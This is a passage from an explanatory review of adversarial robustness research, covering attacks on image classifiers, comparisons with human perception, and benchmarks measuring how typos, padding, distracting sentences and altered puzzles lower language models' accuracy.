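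Training a network on altered images protects it against such images much better than training it with random noise. In the 2014 experiments, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered by the one-step rule. Training with random noise of the same strength left the error at 86% to 90%, because random noise hardly ever produces the harmful combination of pixel changes. Training on digits altered by the rule cut the error to 17.9%.

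### How researchers test a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still gets right after an attack has searched for the most misleading changes within the limit. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones fail.

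The bound can be far too high if a defence merely hides the gradient. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The pictures that would fool the network still exist. *Bio-inspired Robustness* (Machiraju, Choung and colleagues, 2021) lists warning signs of this problem, including one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones, random changes that beat computed ones, and a success rate that does not rise towards 100% as the limit on the size of the changes grows.

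Researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them. Two are improved versions of the step-by-step attack, and one of these aims at particular wrong labels. A third looks for the nearest point at which the network's answer changes. The last, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help mislead the network, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. The public leaderboard RobustBench runs AutoAttack on defended networks and also accepts results from attacks tailored to one defence. It ranks each network by the lowest robust accuracy any of these attacks has produced.

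### The best results and what they cost

An ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested got 94.8% of the small CIFAR-10 pictures right, but 0% when AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, and the best defended network got 75.3% right under the same attack.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set that record and two others. The table lists all three beside Bunzel's figures for accuracy on clean (unaltered) pictures.

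| Pictures | Limit per pixel value | Record robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, average of the ten most robust models | Clean accuracy, best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 74.9% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 77.9% | 91.0% |

Robust models are thus considerably less accurate on unaltered images, partly because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 percentage points, down from 12.

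The records may be slightly too high. *MeanSparse* modifies an adversarially trained network by replacing any internal value close to its average with that average. This makes the network flat in those places, much as rounding does. On CIFAR-100 it appeared to raise robust accuracy from 42.7% to 44.8%. But according to RobustBench, a tailored attack that substitutes a slope for the flat parts lowers the figure to 42.3%, slightly below the original 42.7%. If the same is true of CIFAR-10, the best real figure there is closer to Bartoldson and colleagues' previous record of 73.7%.

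Training larger networks on more pictures is unlikely to close the gap on its own. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and estimated that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

### Why networks respond to changes that people don't notice

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the perturbations exploit real patterns, features of a picture that predict its category well but are easy to disturb and mean nothing to people. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, quotes their description of such features as "highly predictive, yet brittle". Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

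Their main evidence came from an experiment in which they altered pictures until a network misclassified them, then relabelled each one with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, such as an obvious dog with the label "cat". But a new network trained on them recognised ordinary, correctly labelled photographs much better than chance. Only the perturbations in the training pictures matched the labels, so the perturbations must have contained information that a network can use to recognise real cats.

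This explanation also accounts for two other findings. Perturbations that mislead one network can also mislead another because both have learned the same fragile patterns from similar pictures. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures because it makes a network stop using patterns that help on those pictures.

Some of the patterns may, however, be meaningful to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that several networks produced for the same picture. This cancelled out the parts specific to each network and revealed recognisable shapes, including parts of a frog.

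Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, that networks accept far too many images as members of each category. They started from random noise and changed it step by step until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. Having collected many such images, they measured how many independent ways the images varied, using the variance v along each direction:

```
dimension = (v1 + v2 + v3 + ...)² / (v1² + v2² + v3² + ...)
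```

If the images vary equally in two directions and not at all in a third, the dimension is (1 + 1 + 0)² / (1 + 1 + 0) = 2. On CIFAR-10, the images that an ordinary network classified as one category had a dimension of about 3,060, out of a maximum of 3,072, while real photographs of one category had a dimension of about 10. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every picture, so a small change to a picture of a dog is enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

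Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets of accepted images had higher robust accuracy, as the theory predicts. But adversarial training could produce both effects, so the correlation doesn't prove that larger sets cause the weakness. The figures for people and networks are also less comparable than they look, because the one for people comes from a collection of photographs, while the one for networks comes from a deliberate search for anything they would accept. People recognise cats in cartoons, clouds and embroidery too, and nobody has searched for everything a person would call a cat.

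### Whether people can read a network's nonsense images

Many of the images that mislead networks look like television static or abstract patterns. Zhou and Firestone reported in 2019 that people can often guess which labels a network gives these images. In one experiment, participants chose from 48 labels for each of 48 such images, and about 90% of participants picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

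Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and showed that the 90% figure is misleading, because it counted people as agreeing with the network if they agreed on just two of the 48 images. About 45% of people would have met that standard even if they couldn't see the images. The average person agreed with the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% from guessing, and none of the 335 people agreed on half of them.

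Much of the remaining agreement came from educated guesses. A network labeled one image, a bright orange curve, as a volcano with high confidence. People readily picked "volcano" when the other labels were random, but not when the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit an orange curve equally well. Over ten such images, agreement fell from 50% with random labels to 28.5% with labels that also fit the image, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Agreement also depended on which images the researchers chose, and it disappeared for some types of image.

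These findings count against the idea that networks recognise objects as people do. They are little help in judging robustness, since a nonsense image has no right answer that a perturbation could lead the network away from.

### What people do with altered photographs

Bartoldson and colleagues made a direct comparison on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack had beaten their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, and three members of the team classified those altered pictures themselves. They got about 64% right on average. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test, the researchers assumed that people would also get right all 7,371 pictures that the network had withstood:

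```
(7,371 + about 1,675) / 10,000  =  90.5%
```

The best networks keep about 75% and people perhaps 90%. The human figure is rough and comes from three people, all of whom had worked on the project.

The researchers judged that 727 of the pictures that people got wrong no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had in effect turned the picture into one of a different animal. A change of 8/255 can do this in a picture only 32 pixels wide. Such pictures don't fit the definition of a perturbation, since the right answer has changed. Without them, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

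Elsayed and colleagues (2018) tried to mislead people with larger photographs. They computed changes that fooled several networks at once, then showed people the changed pictures for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes than with the originals. Borji objects that the changes were visible, the effect was small, and any distortion, such as blur, might have done the same. Against the last objection, the experiment found that adding the same changes upside down, which disturbs the picture just as much, caused fewer mistakes.

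Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used a more sensitive test. They showed people two altered versions of one picture, for example a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. The changes to one version pushed networks towards "cat". People chose that version slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two brightness levels out of 255. Human vision evidently registers some of the same patterns as the networks, but a slight preference in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than mistaking a vase for a cat.

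The image changes that affect people most are computed on networks that have had adversarial training, known as robust networks. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that changes computed on ordinary networks barely affected people's answers, while changes of the same size computed on robust networks often altered what people reported seeing and could steer them towards a category chosen in advance. These changes were much larger than the ones that cause errors in an ordinary network. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, extra viewing time may not help people find the right answer, so haste may not explain the result.

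Guo and colleagues (2022) used a network to predict how neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex would respond to a picture, computed changes to the picture that should alter those responses, and showed the altered pictures to monkeys. The neurons were about as sensitive to such changes as the units of networks with adversarial training. The monkeys might still identify the objects correctly, because a decision draws on many neurons and their errors may partly cancel.

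### Why the comparison is unequal

An attacker who has a copy of a network can compute its exact gradient. Nobody can do this for a brain, so researchers have used networks to compute all the perturbations they have shown to people, hoping these would mislead people too.

Testing a network only with perturbations computed on a different network can make it seem much more robust than it is. In a 2013 experiment with digit networks, perturbations computed on a network with two layers of 100 units always fooled that network, but they fooled one with layers of 200 units only 6.6% of the time. Perturbations computed on the larger network itself fooled it every time.

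Square Attack needs no gradient, so it could in principle be used on a person. But it commonly makes up to 5,000 attempts on a single picture. At two seconds each, that would take a volunteer nearly three hours, and the volunteer would remember the picture. The attacker also uses the network's exact probabilities to see whether each attempt came slightly closer to changing its answer, while a person would give only a label such as "cat".

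Bartoldson and colleagues also gave their 2,629 altered pictures to GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023. It classified 44% correctly, compared with about 64% for people. This comparison is fairer than the one with the defended network, because the attack targeted neither GPT-4 nor people. But GPT-4 did not classify the unaltered versions, so some of its errors may have come from the pictures' small size rather than the alterations.

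Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, covered photographs with semi-transparent geometric patterns, a method that requires no gradient. Six people chose from ten categories without a time limit and were over 93% accurate at every pattern strength. Several models' accuracy fell sharply even at the lightest setting, though one model trained on similar patterns did much better. The comparison still favours people somewhat, since the researchers chose the pattern because it reduced some models' accuracy the most.

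Borji argues that human blind spots differ in kind from those of neural networks, because creating a visual illusion takes great skill while fooling a network takes a single step along the gradient. He is right that human vision has proved much more reliable in practice. But a network is easy to attack partly because attackers have its gradient, and illusions might be easy to make too if we had a gradient for the brain.

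The January claim is well supported for ordinary image networks, which fail completely under changes that people hardly notice. People also appear to be more robust than networks with adversarial training, but by an unknown amount. Changes computed on ordinary networks barely affect people who have time to look, while changes computed on robust networks affect them strongly. The measured robustness of people therefore depends on how well the network used for the attack approximates a human brain, and it is only an upper bound on their true robustness, as a network's score under AutoAttack is.

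## Test language models with typos, added text and reworded problems

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by one brightness level without anyone noticing, but most edits to text are easy to see. Exceptions include adding an invisible character or replacing a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet. Tests of language models mostly use ordinary changes, such as typing mistakes, stray spaces and different wording, rather than changes computed to cause errors. These tests are directly relevant to the January claim, which comes from a chapter about language.

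### How to run the test

A sound test has four steps:

1. Researchers choose the changes and their strength, for example a typo in one word out of ten.
2. They confirm that the right answer is still the same. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) accepts a changed maths problem only if it keeps the original numbers and answer, and a language model also checks that the meaning has survived.
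3. They run several variants of each question, because a single typo may land on a word that doesn't matter.
4. They compare the answers question by question as well as on average.

The last step matters because an average can hide most of the effect. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes 68 ready-made text changes, one of which swaps easily confused words. This swap changed about fifty of each model's answers but barely changed its average score, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

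The second step is harder than it looks. Tran used a language model to judge whether changed texts kept their meaning. All the texts with changed formatting passed, but only 74% of those with word-level edits such as typos and missing words did. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a far better result for similar edits, with only 5 of 2,400 changed questions judged to have lost information needed for the answer. Human experts who checked a smaller sample mostly agreed with these judgments.

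Tran's judge had to decide whether two texts mean the same, while the other judge had to decide whether the original answer still holds. The second question is better for testing accuracy, since a typo can make a sentence clumsy but leave the problem solvable. The five failures show that breaking up a phrase like "greater than" can change the logic of a question, and that deleting "of" or "to" can make it unclear how two quantities are related.

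### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

A model's answers to a set of questions vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and the same question may get a right answer in one version and a wrong one in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the results, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

```
total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question
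```

Suppose a model answers four versions of each of two questions. If each answer is scored 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the variance of the scores is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones.

| Question | Right answers | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Both together | 6 of 8 | total variance: 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 |

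The average variance within a question is 0.125, two thirds of the total. The remaining third comes from B being harder than A. In the real data, changes to the text accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the openly available models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones.

A smaller share due to the text does not necessarily mean that a model's answers are more stable. If the model in the example also got a third question wrong in all four versions, that share would fall from two thirds to one third, though its answers would be no more stable. The shares are also upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. A model can give different answers to an identical question, and the calculation includes that variation in the share due to the text.

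### Results from Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, which range from school science to graduate-level questions. They made four kinds of change:

- Word-level changes include typos, missing words and extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Added context includes a persona for the model and an emotional appeal.
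- Paraphrases reword the question. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote them.

The table shows the largest average drop in accuracy within each kind, in percentage points, for five of the models.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
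| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did almost no harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may make questions easier when it rewords them, because it standardises the language, so paraphrases by people could be a harder test. The workshop's October 2026 paper calls the leading models robust to paraphrased questions and unusual formatting. This fits the results for Claude Opus 4.5 but only partly fits those for GPT-5.

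Padding is the clearest case of a trivial change making a model perform worse. Putting a few quotation marks around a question would hardly affect a person, but it lowered the smallest Llama model's score by more than 20 points. The commercial models' scores fell by less than 2 points.

Each word-level figure is the drop from the word-level change that lowered the model's score most, so it is larger than the drop ordinary typing would cause. For Claude Opus 4.5, that change was adding runs of up to ten spaces throughout the text, often inside words. Typos lowered its score by 4.3 points, and spaces around punctuation lowered it by only 0.2. The average drop across all six word-level changes was 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5.

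The typos were also dense. In the standard setting, each word has a 50% chance of containing one, so a question might read "Whcih planet is cloesst to teh sun?", and few people type that badly. One or two typos would be a better test of whether a model withstands minor changes. Romanou and colleagues found that the losses of two large open models grew as the number of typos increased.

A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open models, some of which started within two or three points of each other, so a small drop in score was enough to swap two of them. This is a good reason to distrust narrow leads on a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a weak model can score as well as a strong one.

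Word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's success on a set of coding tasks from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied the broken words into its program. Code that refers to "numbe r" doesn't run, even if the logic is right. A human programmer would have fixed the name without thinking, so this is a real weakness, though a narrower one than the drop suggests.

Writing out its reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss on the most harmful word-level changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning, so its results probably understate what it can do. Newer models have since replaced both.

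### GPT-5.4 with one word in ten mistyped

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, used a gentler setting, with a single wrong character in 10% of the words. They either replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard ("explains" became "expkains") or swapped two adjacent letters ("melted" became "meltde").

The tasks were answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, choosing between ways of doing everyday physical tasks, choosing how a description continues, and solving school maths problems. GPT-5.4 answered 100 questions from each task, with its reasoning mode off and on.

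| Tasks | Reasoning | Clean text | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| All four | On | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Maths only | Off | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| Maths only | On | 96% | 87% | 73% |
| Other three | Off | 88.7% | 77.7% | 87.0% |
| Other three | On | 88.7% | 72.0% | 84.7% |

The typos in the maths tests could change digits, so the results don't measure only how well models tolerate typos. If a swap turns 48 eggs into 84, the problem has a different right answer, and a person who solved it correctly would also be marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues examined problems that four smaller models had solved before the change. The models then got the problem wrong 77% of the time when a letter swap affected a number, compared with 33% when it affected only words. Zhu and colleagues explain that a number, unlike most words, can't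 be worked out from the rest of the text, but this is also true for human readers. Romanou and colleagues avoided this by keeping typos out of mathematical expressions.

With the maths problems excluded, swapped letters lowered GPT-5.4's score by less than 2 points with reasoning off and by 4 with it on. Altered numbers may therefore explain much of the damage that swaps appeared to do. Neighbouring-key typos still lowered the score by 11 points with reasoning off and 17 with it on, a large loss for one wrong letter in every tenth word. Swaps may do less harm because they keep all the letters of a word, while a wrong key replaces one.

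Surprisingly, reasoning made the losses larger. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. However, the two modes differ by only about 23 answers out of 400 on the text with neighbouring-key typos, and the reasoning mode lost less on the questions about physical tasks. Reasoning also slightly reduced the losses of Claude Opus 4.5, so the finding needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

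Filler words such as "um" and "you know" had almost no effect on the smaller models. Qwen3.5 9B solved 84.5% of the maths problems in clean text and 84.0% with filler words, but only 56.9% with swapped letters. Extra length alone therefore does little harm. The researchers didn't test GPT-5.4 with filler words.

### Whether broken tokens cause the errors

A language model reads text as tokens rather than letters. Its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a single token for most common words but has to assemble a typo such as "expkains" from fragments. Zhu and colleagues propose that typos cause errors because the fragments no longer identify the word and because they draw attention, the weight that a transformer gives to each token, away from the rest of the question. In one maths problem, typos raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63. The fragments took 67% of the attention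 in some middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and its answer changed from the correct 14 to 4.

To test this, the researchers ran a model on a clean and a mistyped version of the same problem, then copied parts of the clean run into the run with typos. They restored the attention pattern, the content of the tokens, or both. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy came back. A negative figure means the model did worse than with the typos alone.

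| Restored from the clean run | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −41% | −25% | −59% |
| Token content | 56% | 25% | −27% |
| Both | 71% | 54% | 45% |

Typos had lowered Llama's score by 34 points, so restoring both brought back about 24. Restoring attention alone probably does harm because attention then goes to the right position, but that position holds the wrong word. Results for a fourth model, Qwen3.5 9B, were too uncertain to interpret.

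The experiment supports the idea that content and attention have to match, but it is weaker evidence that fragments cause the errors. Restoring both content and attention effectively gives the model most of the original sentence, which would help whatever the cause. Each figure also comes from only 100 problems, and the true recovery for Llama with both restored could be anywhere from 41% to about 100%.

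Some of the researchers' other results suggest that the number of fragments alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. They gave Llama 3.3 70B maths problems with errors typical of scanned text, which broke words into more fragments than letter swaps did. The model still solved 91% of these problems, compared with 95% in clean text and 79% with swapped letters. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragments lower accuracy only when they are unfamiliar.

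In a further experiment, swapped letters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score only from 69.4% to 68.2%. In the main experiment, the same kind and density of typos had lowered the model's score from 69.8% to 42.0%. This difference, which Zhu and colleagues don't explain, makes the size of the effect hard to judge.

Researchers can isolate the tokeniser's effect more cleanly by keeping the text the same and changing only where it is cut. For example, "unbreakable" could enter the model as "unb", "reak" and "able". Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that models can handle such cuts even without having been trained on them. Stronger models generally coped better, though performance fell as the cuts departed further from the usual ones. But splitting text into single characters improved results by up to 14% on tasks such as manipulating strings of letters, and grouping digits from the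 right improved arithmetic with large numbers by up to 33%.

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) followed one model, OLMo 2 7B, through its training. As training went on, different ways of splitting the same text into tokens produced more and more similar activity in all layers except the last, but the similarity never became complete. Different splits still led to different answers, and the model sometimes solved a problem with an unusual split but not with the usual one.

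Broken tokens therefore only partly explain why typos hurt models. A typo also removes information, because the reader has to guess which word the writer meant, so its effect depends heavily on where it falls. When Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in the parts of maths problems needed for the solution, models' scores fell by 21 points, compared with only 2.5 points for the same number of swaps in an irrelevant sentence.

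Correcting the text before the model answers works poorly. A spelling checker recovered 30% of the lost accuracy on passage questions with keyboard errors, but lowered accuracy further in both tests with swapped letters. When Llama 3.1 8B corrected the text instead, its score on the passage questions fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the answers depended on. People usually correct typos as they read without changing the rest of the text.

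### Why some models lose more than others

Many other studies report losses from typos, but these vary too much for any single figure to be typical. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024, fell from 82.1% to 74.9% on a broad test of knowledge when 5% of the words had a typo. With typos in 75% of the words, it scored 68.8%, a further drop of 6.1 points, compared with 7.2 points for the first 5%.

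Larger models are often, but not always, more robust. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), heavy typos changed 16% of answers from a model with 0.8 billion weights and 6% from one with 9 billion. The smaller model rarely changed its answers on medical cases, where several symptoms point to the same decision and the model can do without a few damaged words. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness across a range of open models. Such measurements are noisy, and on some tests small models scored slightly higher with typos than without them.

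A model that is accurate on clean text can still lose accuracy when the text has typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared how well 41 models identified what users of a voice assistant wanted. Qwen2 7B was the most accurate on clean text, but typos lowered its score nearly nine times as much as that of its successor, Qwen2.5 7B, which lost only 1.3 points. The study used a single random set of typos, so the ratio might differ with another set.

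Training is a likely cause of such differences, as it was for distorted photographs. Some developers now deliberately train models on typos. For *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-centred model, native speakers wrote questions with misspellings, mixed dialects and words run together. The developers used a language model to generate more from them, then trained on 5,131 of the results. This training may make a model robust to the mistakes its developers thought of but leave it fragile to others, as happened with early image networks and noise.

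### Irrelevant sentences

In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school maths problems and found that the language models of the time were easily distracted. The next year, the GSM-Symbolic benchmark turned such problems into templates and filled in different details. Models' results varied substantially between versions of the same problem, according to *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026). The 2023 study and GSM-Symbolic became standard evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning, but they tested models that are now several generations old.

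Later models are less affected, but the problem remains. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bengali maths problems with distracting details added. In a problem about how many mangoes a girl has left, for instance, the added detail might be how many her brother has. The accuracy of one small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models trained to reason at length did much better overall but still lost 14 to 20 percentage points, and they produced about five times as much text per problem.

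An extra sentence hurts more when it looks relevant. The most harmful details in *DAGGER* were quantities that belonged to another person or thing in the same story. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) tested 26 models on statistics questions with and without irrelevant text. Each model answered every version 30 times, and the average change was close to zero.

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, unchanged questions with altered half-finished solutions to complete. Adding irrelevant remarks between the steps, such as the year in which somebody in the problem was born, lowered accuracy by 0% to 6%. Adding a false calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 8, lowered it by 50% to 60% in small models and much less in large ones. A false calculation is not strictly a perturbation, because it gives the model wrong information to build on.

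Ríos-García and colleagues asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to count the items in lists that had no duplicates and a clear mark between items. How well the models counted depended on what the items were. Across six categories, including cities, chemicals and emojis, the gap between a model's best and worst category was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6 for Kimi K2. The gap remained when the lists had equal numbers of tokens, so the length of chemical names doesn't fully explain it. Nobody gave the lists to people, who might also lose their place more easily among chemicals than among cities.

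### Altered puzzles

Another popular test changes a famous puzzle so that the well-known answer is wrong. In a riddle quoted in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is nothing to explain. A model that still brings up the horse has recognised the original riddle but missed the change.

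These small edits to the wording change the right answer, so they measure whether a model notices a change that matters, rather than its robustness. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tests this by altering 25 classic puzzles so that the same kind of reasoning leads to a different answer, which a model can't simply remember.

The failures are real, but their frequency is weak evidence of how often a model misreads ordinary questions. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) asked people to make famous puzzles trivial with a minimal edit. In one puzzle, people walk past 100 lockers, opening and closing them by a rule, and Google's Gemini answered the trivial version with 10, the answer to the original. But the instructions told the puzzle writers to check that large models got the edited puzzle wrong, and to try again if the models got it right. A collection made this way is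 bound to show models failing, much as pictures chosen to fool a particular network made that network look worse than people.

The newest leading model in any of these studies is GPT-5.4. Models have improved quickly since then, and the leading models of late 2026 may lose less accuracy from typos and distractions, or lose it from different changes to the input. But these studies give little reason to assume that more capable models are automatically more robust. GPT-5.4 lost about as much accuracy from neighbouring-key typos as GPT-4o did, even though it scored higher on clean text.

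### What people do with the same text

Researchers have tested people and models on the same distorted photographs, but they mostly haven't done this with mistyped text. Zhu and colleagues describe typos as "transparent to human readers" but tested no readers. In Brittlebench, three experts judged whether a sample of the changed questions could still be answered. This shows that the questions still contained the necessary information, but not how often people would have found the answer.

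Other studies have asked people to judge typos, but not to solve problems containing them. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) had speakers of seven languages judge whether artificial typos looked natural. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) had people check whether the altered text was still readable and kept its meaning. It warns that heavy typos may destroy information needed for the task.

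People would very likely lose no points from a misspelt "explains", but it is much less certain that they would keep their full score on a difficult exam with a typo in every second word, including some technical terms. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points in those conditions, and a careful human might lose some too. A cheap experiment could test this by giving half the volunteers the clean questions and half the mistyped ones, with no time limit. For typos, the January claim that people withstand changes that disrupt language models is plausible but untested.

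Language models can sometimes cope with much worse than typos. In 2023 Cao and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could read heavily scrambled text, even though scrambling breaks most words into unfamiliar tokens. This is further evidence that broken tokens don't by themselves prevent understanding. But a model that can read an altered sentence might still do worse at solving a problem in it.

People have limits with scrambled text too. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes words that a smaller language model failed to recover, some of which looked difficult even for human annotators. The letters of "there" also spell "three", so readers need context to tell which word the writer meant, and sometimes both words fit.

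The best comparison of models with people on altered problems comes from analogies between strings of letters. If "abc" changes to "abd", then "ijk" should change to "ijl", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. To make the problem unfamiliar, researchers supply an alphabet in a new order. If the new alphabet runs x, y, l, k, w, b and "xyl" changes to "xyk", then "lkw" should change to "lkb".

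*Response* (2023) tested people and GPT-3 on altered problems of this sort, and disputed an earlier claim that GPT-3 could reason by analogy without special training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) repeated the comparison with later models up to GPT-4. The models did poorly on the unfamiliar alphabets, which suggested they had learned the usual alphabet rather than the idea of an analogy.

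*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) offers a different explanation, that the models had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet. GPT-4 solved these problems about as well as people when it could run a short program to do the counting, but did significantly worse without one. A gap remains, since people managed without a program, but the finding places the weakness in counting, which fits the later results with lists, rather than in the ability to see an analogy.

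People are also less steady than the January claim implies. They tend to judge an operation more favourably if told that 90% of patients survive it than if told that 10% die, though the two statements mean the same thing. Psychologists call this a framing effect. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many studies in which language models show similar effects. The models change their answers depending on how a question is framed, favour options because of their position in a list, and give too much weight to the first number they see. This may be partly because the models learned from text written by people with the same biases.

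Models are clearly worse than people in other respects. The survey cites a study of how old information interferes with recall of new information, for instance when a text gives a value and later updates it. Earlier values disrupted the models' recall of the latest one much more than they disrupt people's. The survey also describes tests of whether a model understands what other people believe. Later models such as GPT-4o pass many of the standard versions but fail when small details of the story change.

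A human baseline can therefore change how we interpret a result. A model that changes its answer when a question gives death rates instead of survival rates has failed a robustness test, but it may be failing in the same way a person does. If so, the result suggests a similarity between models and people, though it is still a fault in a model meant to give reliable advice.

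## Test whether a more brain-like or child-like model is more robust

Models that fail under small input changes also differ from brains and children, but this doesn't show that the differences cause the failures. A network differs from a brain in its learning rule, units, wiring and experience, and any or none of these differences could be the cause. Most experiments looking for the cause have used images.

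### What the experiment needs

The basic design is to train two networks of the same size on the same pictures, one with a brain-like or child-like feature and one without it, and then test both on distortions absent from their training. The distortions need to be new because early networks trained on one kind of noise became very good at that kind and no better at others. If a network trained on blurred pictures handles blur well, that doesn't show that a brain-like or child-like feature made it more robust.

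Some further controls help to show what caused an improvement:

- A scrambled version of the feature. If one network sees blurred pictures first and sharp ones later, as infants do, another should see the same pictures in random order.
- Removal of one part at a time, when the feature has several.
- Repeated training from different random starting weights, since two runs of the same method can differ by a percentage point or more.
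- A check that the feature doesn't merely hide the gradient that an attacker needs, which is known as gradient masking.

Features copied from biology are especially prone to gradient masking. Machiraju and colleagues list randomness and subsampling (keeping only some of the pixels) among the operations that can cause it, and both occur in the visual system. They also reviewed defences inspired by human vision and found that the evidence was often inconclusive because each team tested its defence in its own way.

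Besides the warning signs described earlier, such as a one-step attack doing more damage than a multi-step one, they recommend two comparisons. An attack that uses the network's gradient should do more damage than one made without access to the network. The defended network should also be more accurate than an ordinary one under an attack that needs no gradient. Suppose the ordinary network keeps 20% accuracy under a gradient attack and the defended one keeps 50%, but both keep 20% under a gradient-free attack. The defence has then made the misleading pictures harder to find using gradients without removing any of them.

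In 2017 Nayebi and Ganguli proposed a defence against adversarial attacks, inspired by the way dendrites respond to their inputs. It pushed the network's units towards the flat ends of their activation curves, where gradients are tiny. Brendel and Bethge replied the same year that the attacks had failed only because the computer could not calculate such tiny gradients accurately, and that the attacks worked once the calculation was stabilised.

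### A simulated visual cortex

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues published one of the most thorough experiments of this kind in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They first found that, among 30 image networks, those that better predicted the responses of 102 neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex (V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see) were also more accurate under very small adversarial perturbations. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three networks that had been adversarially trained.

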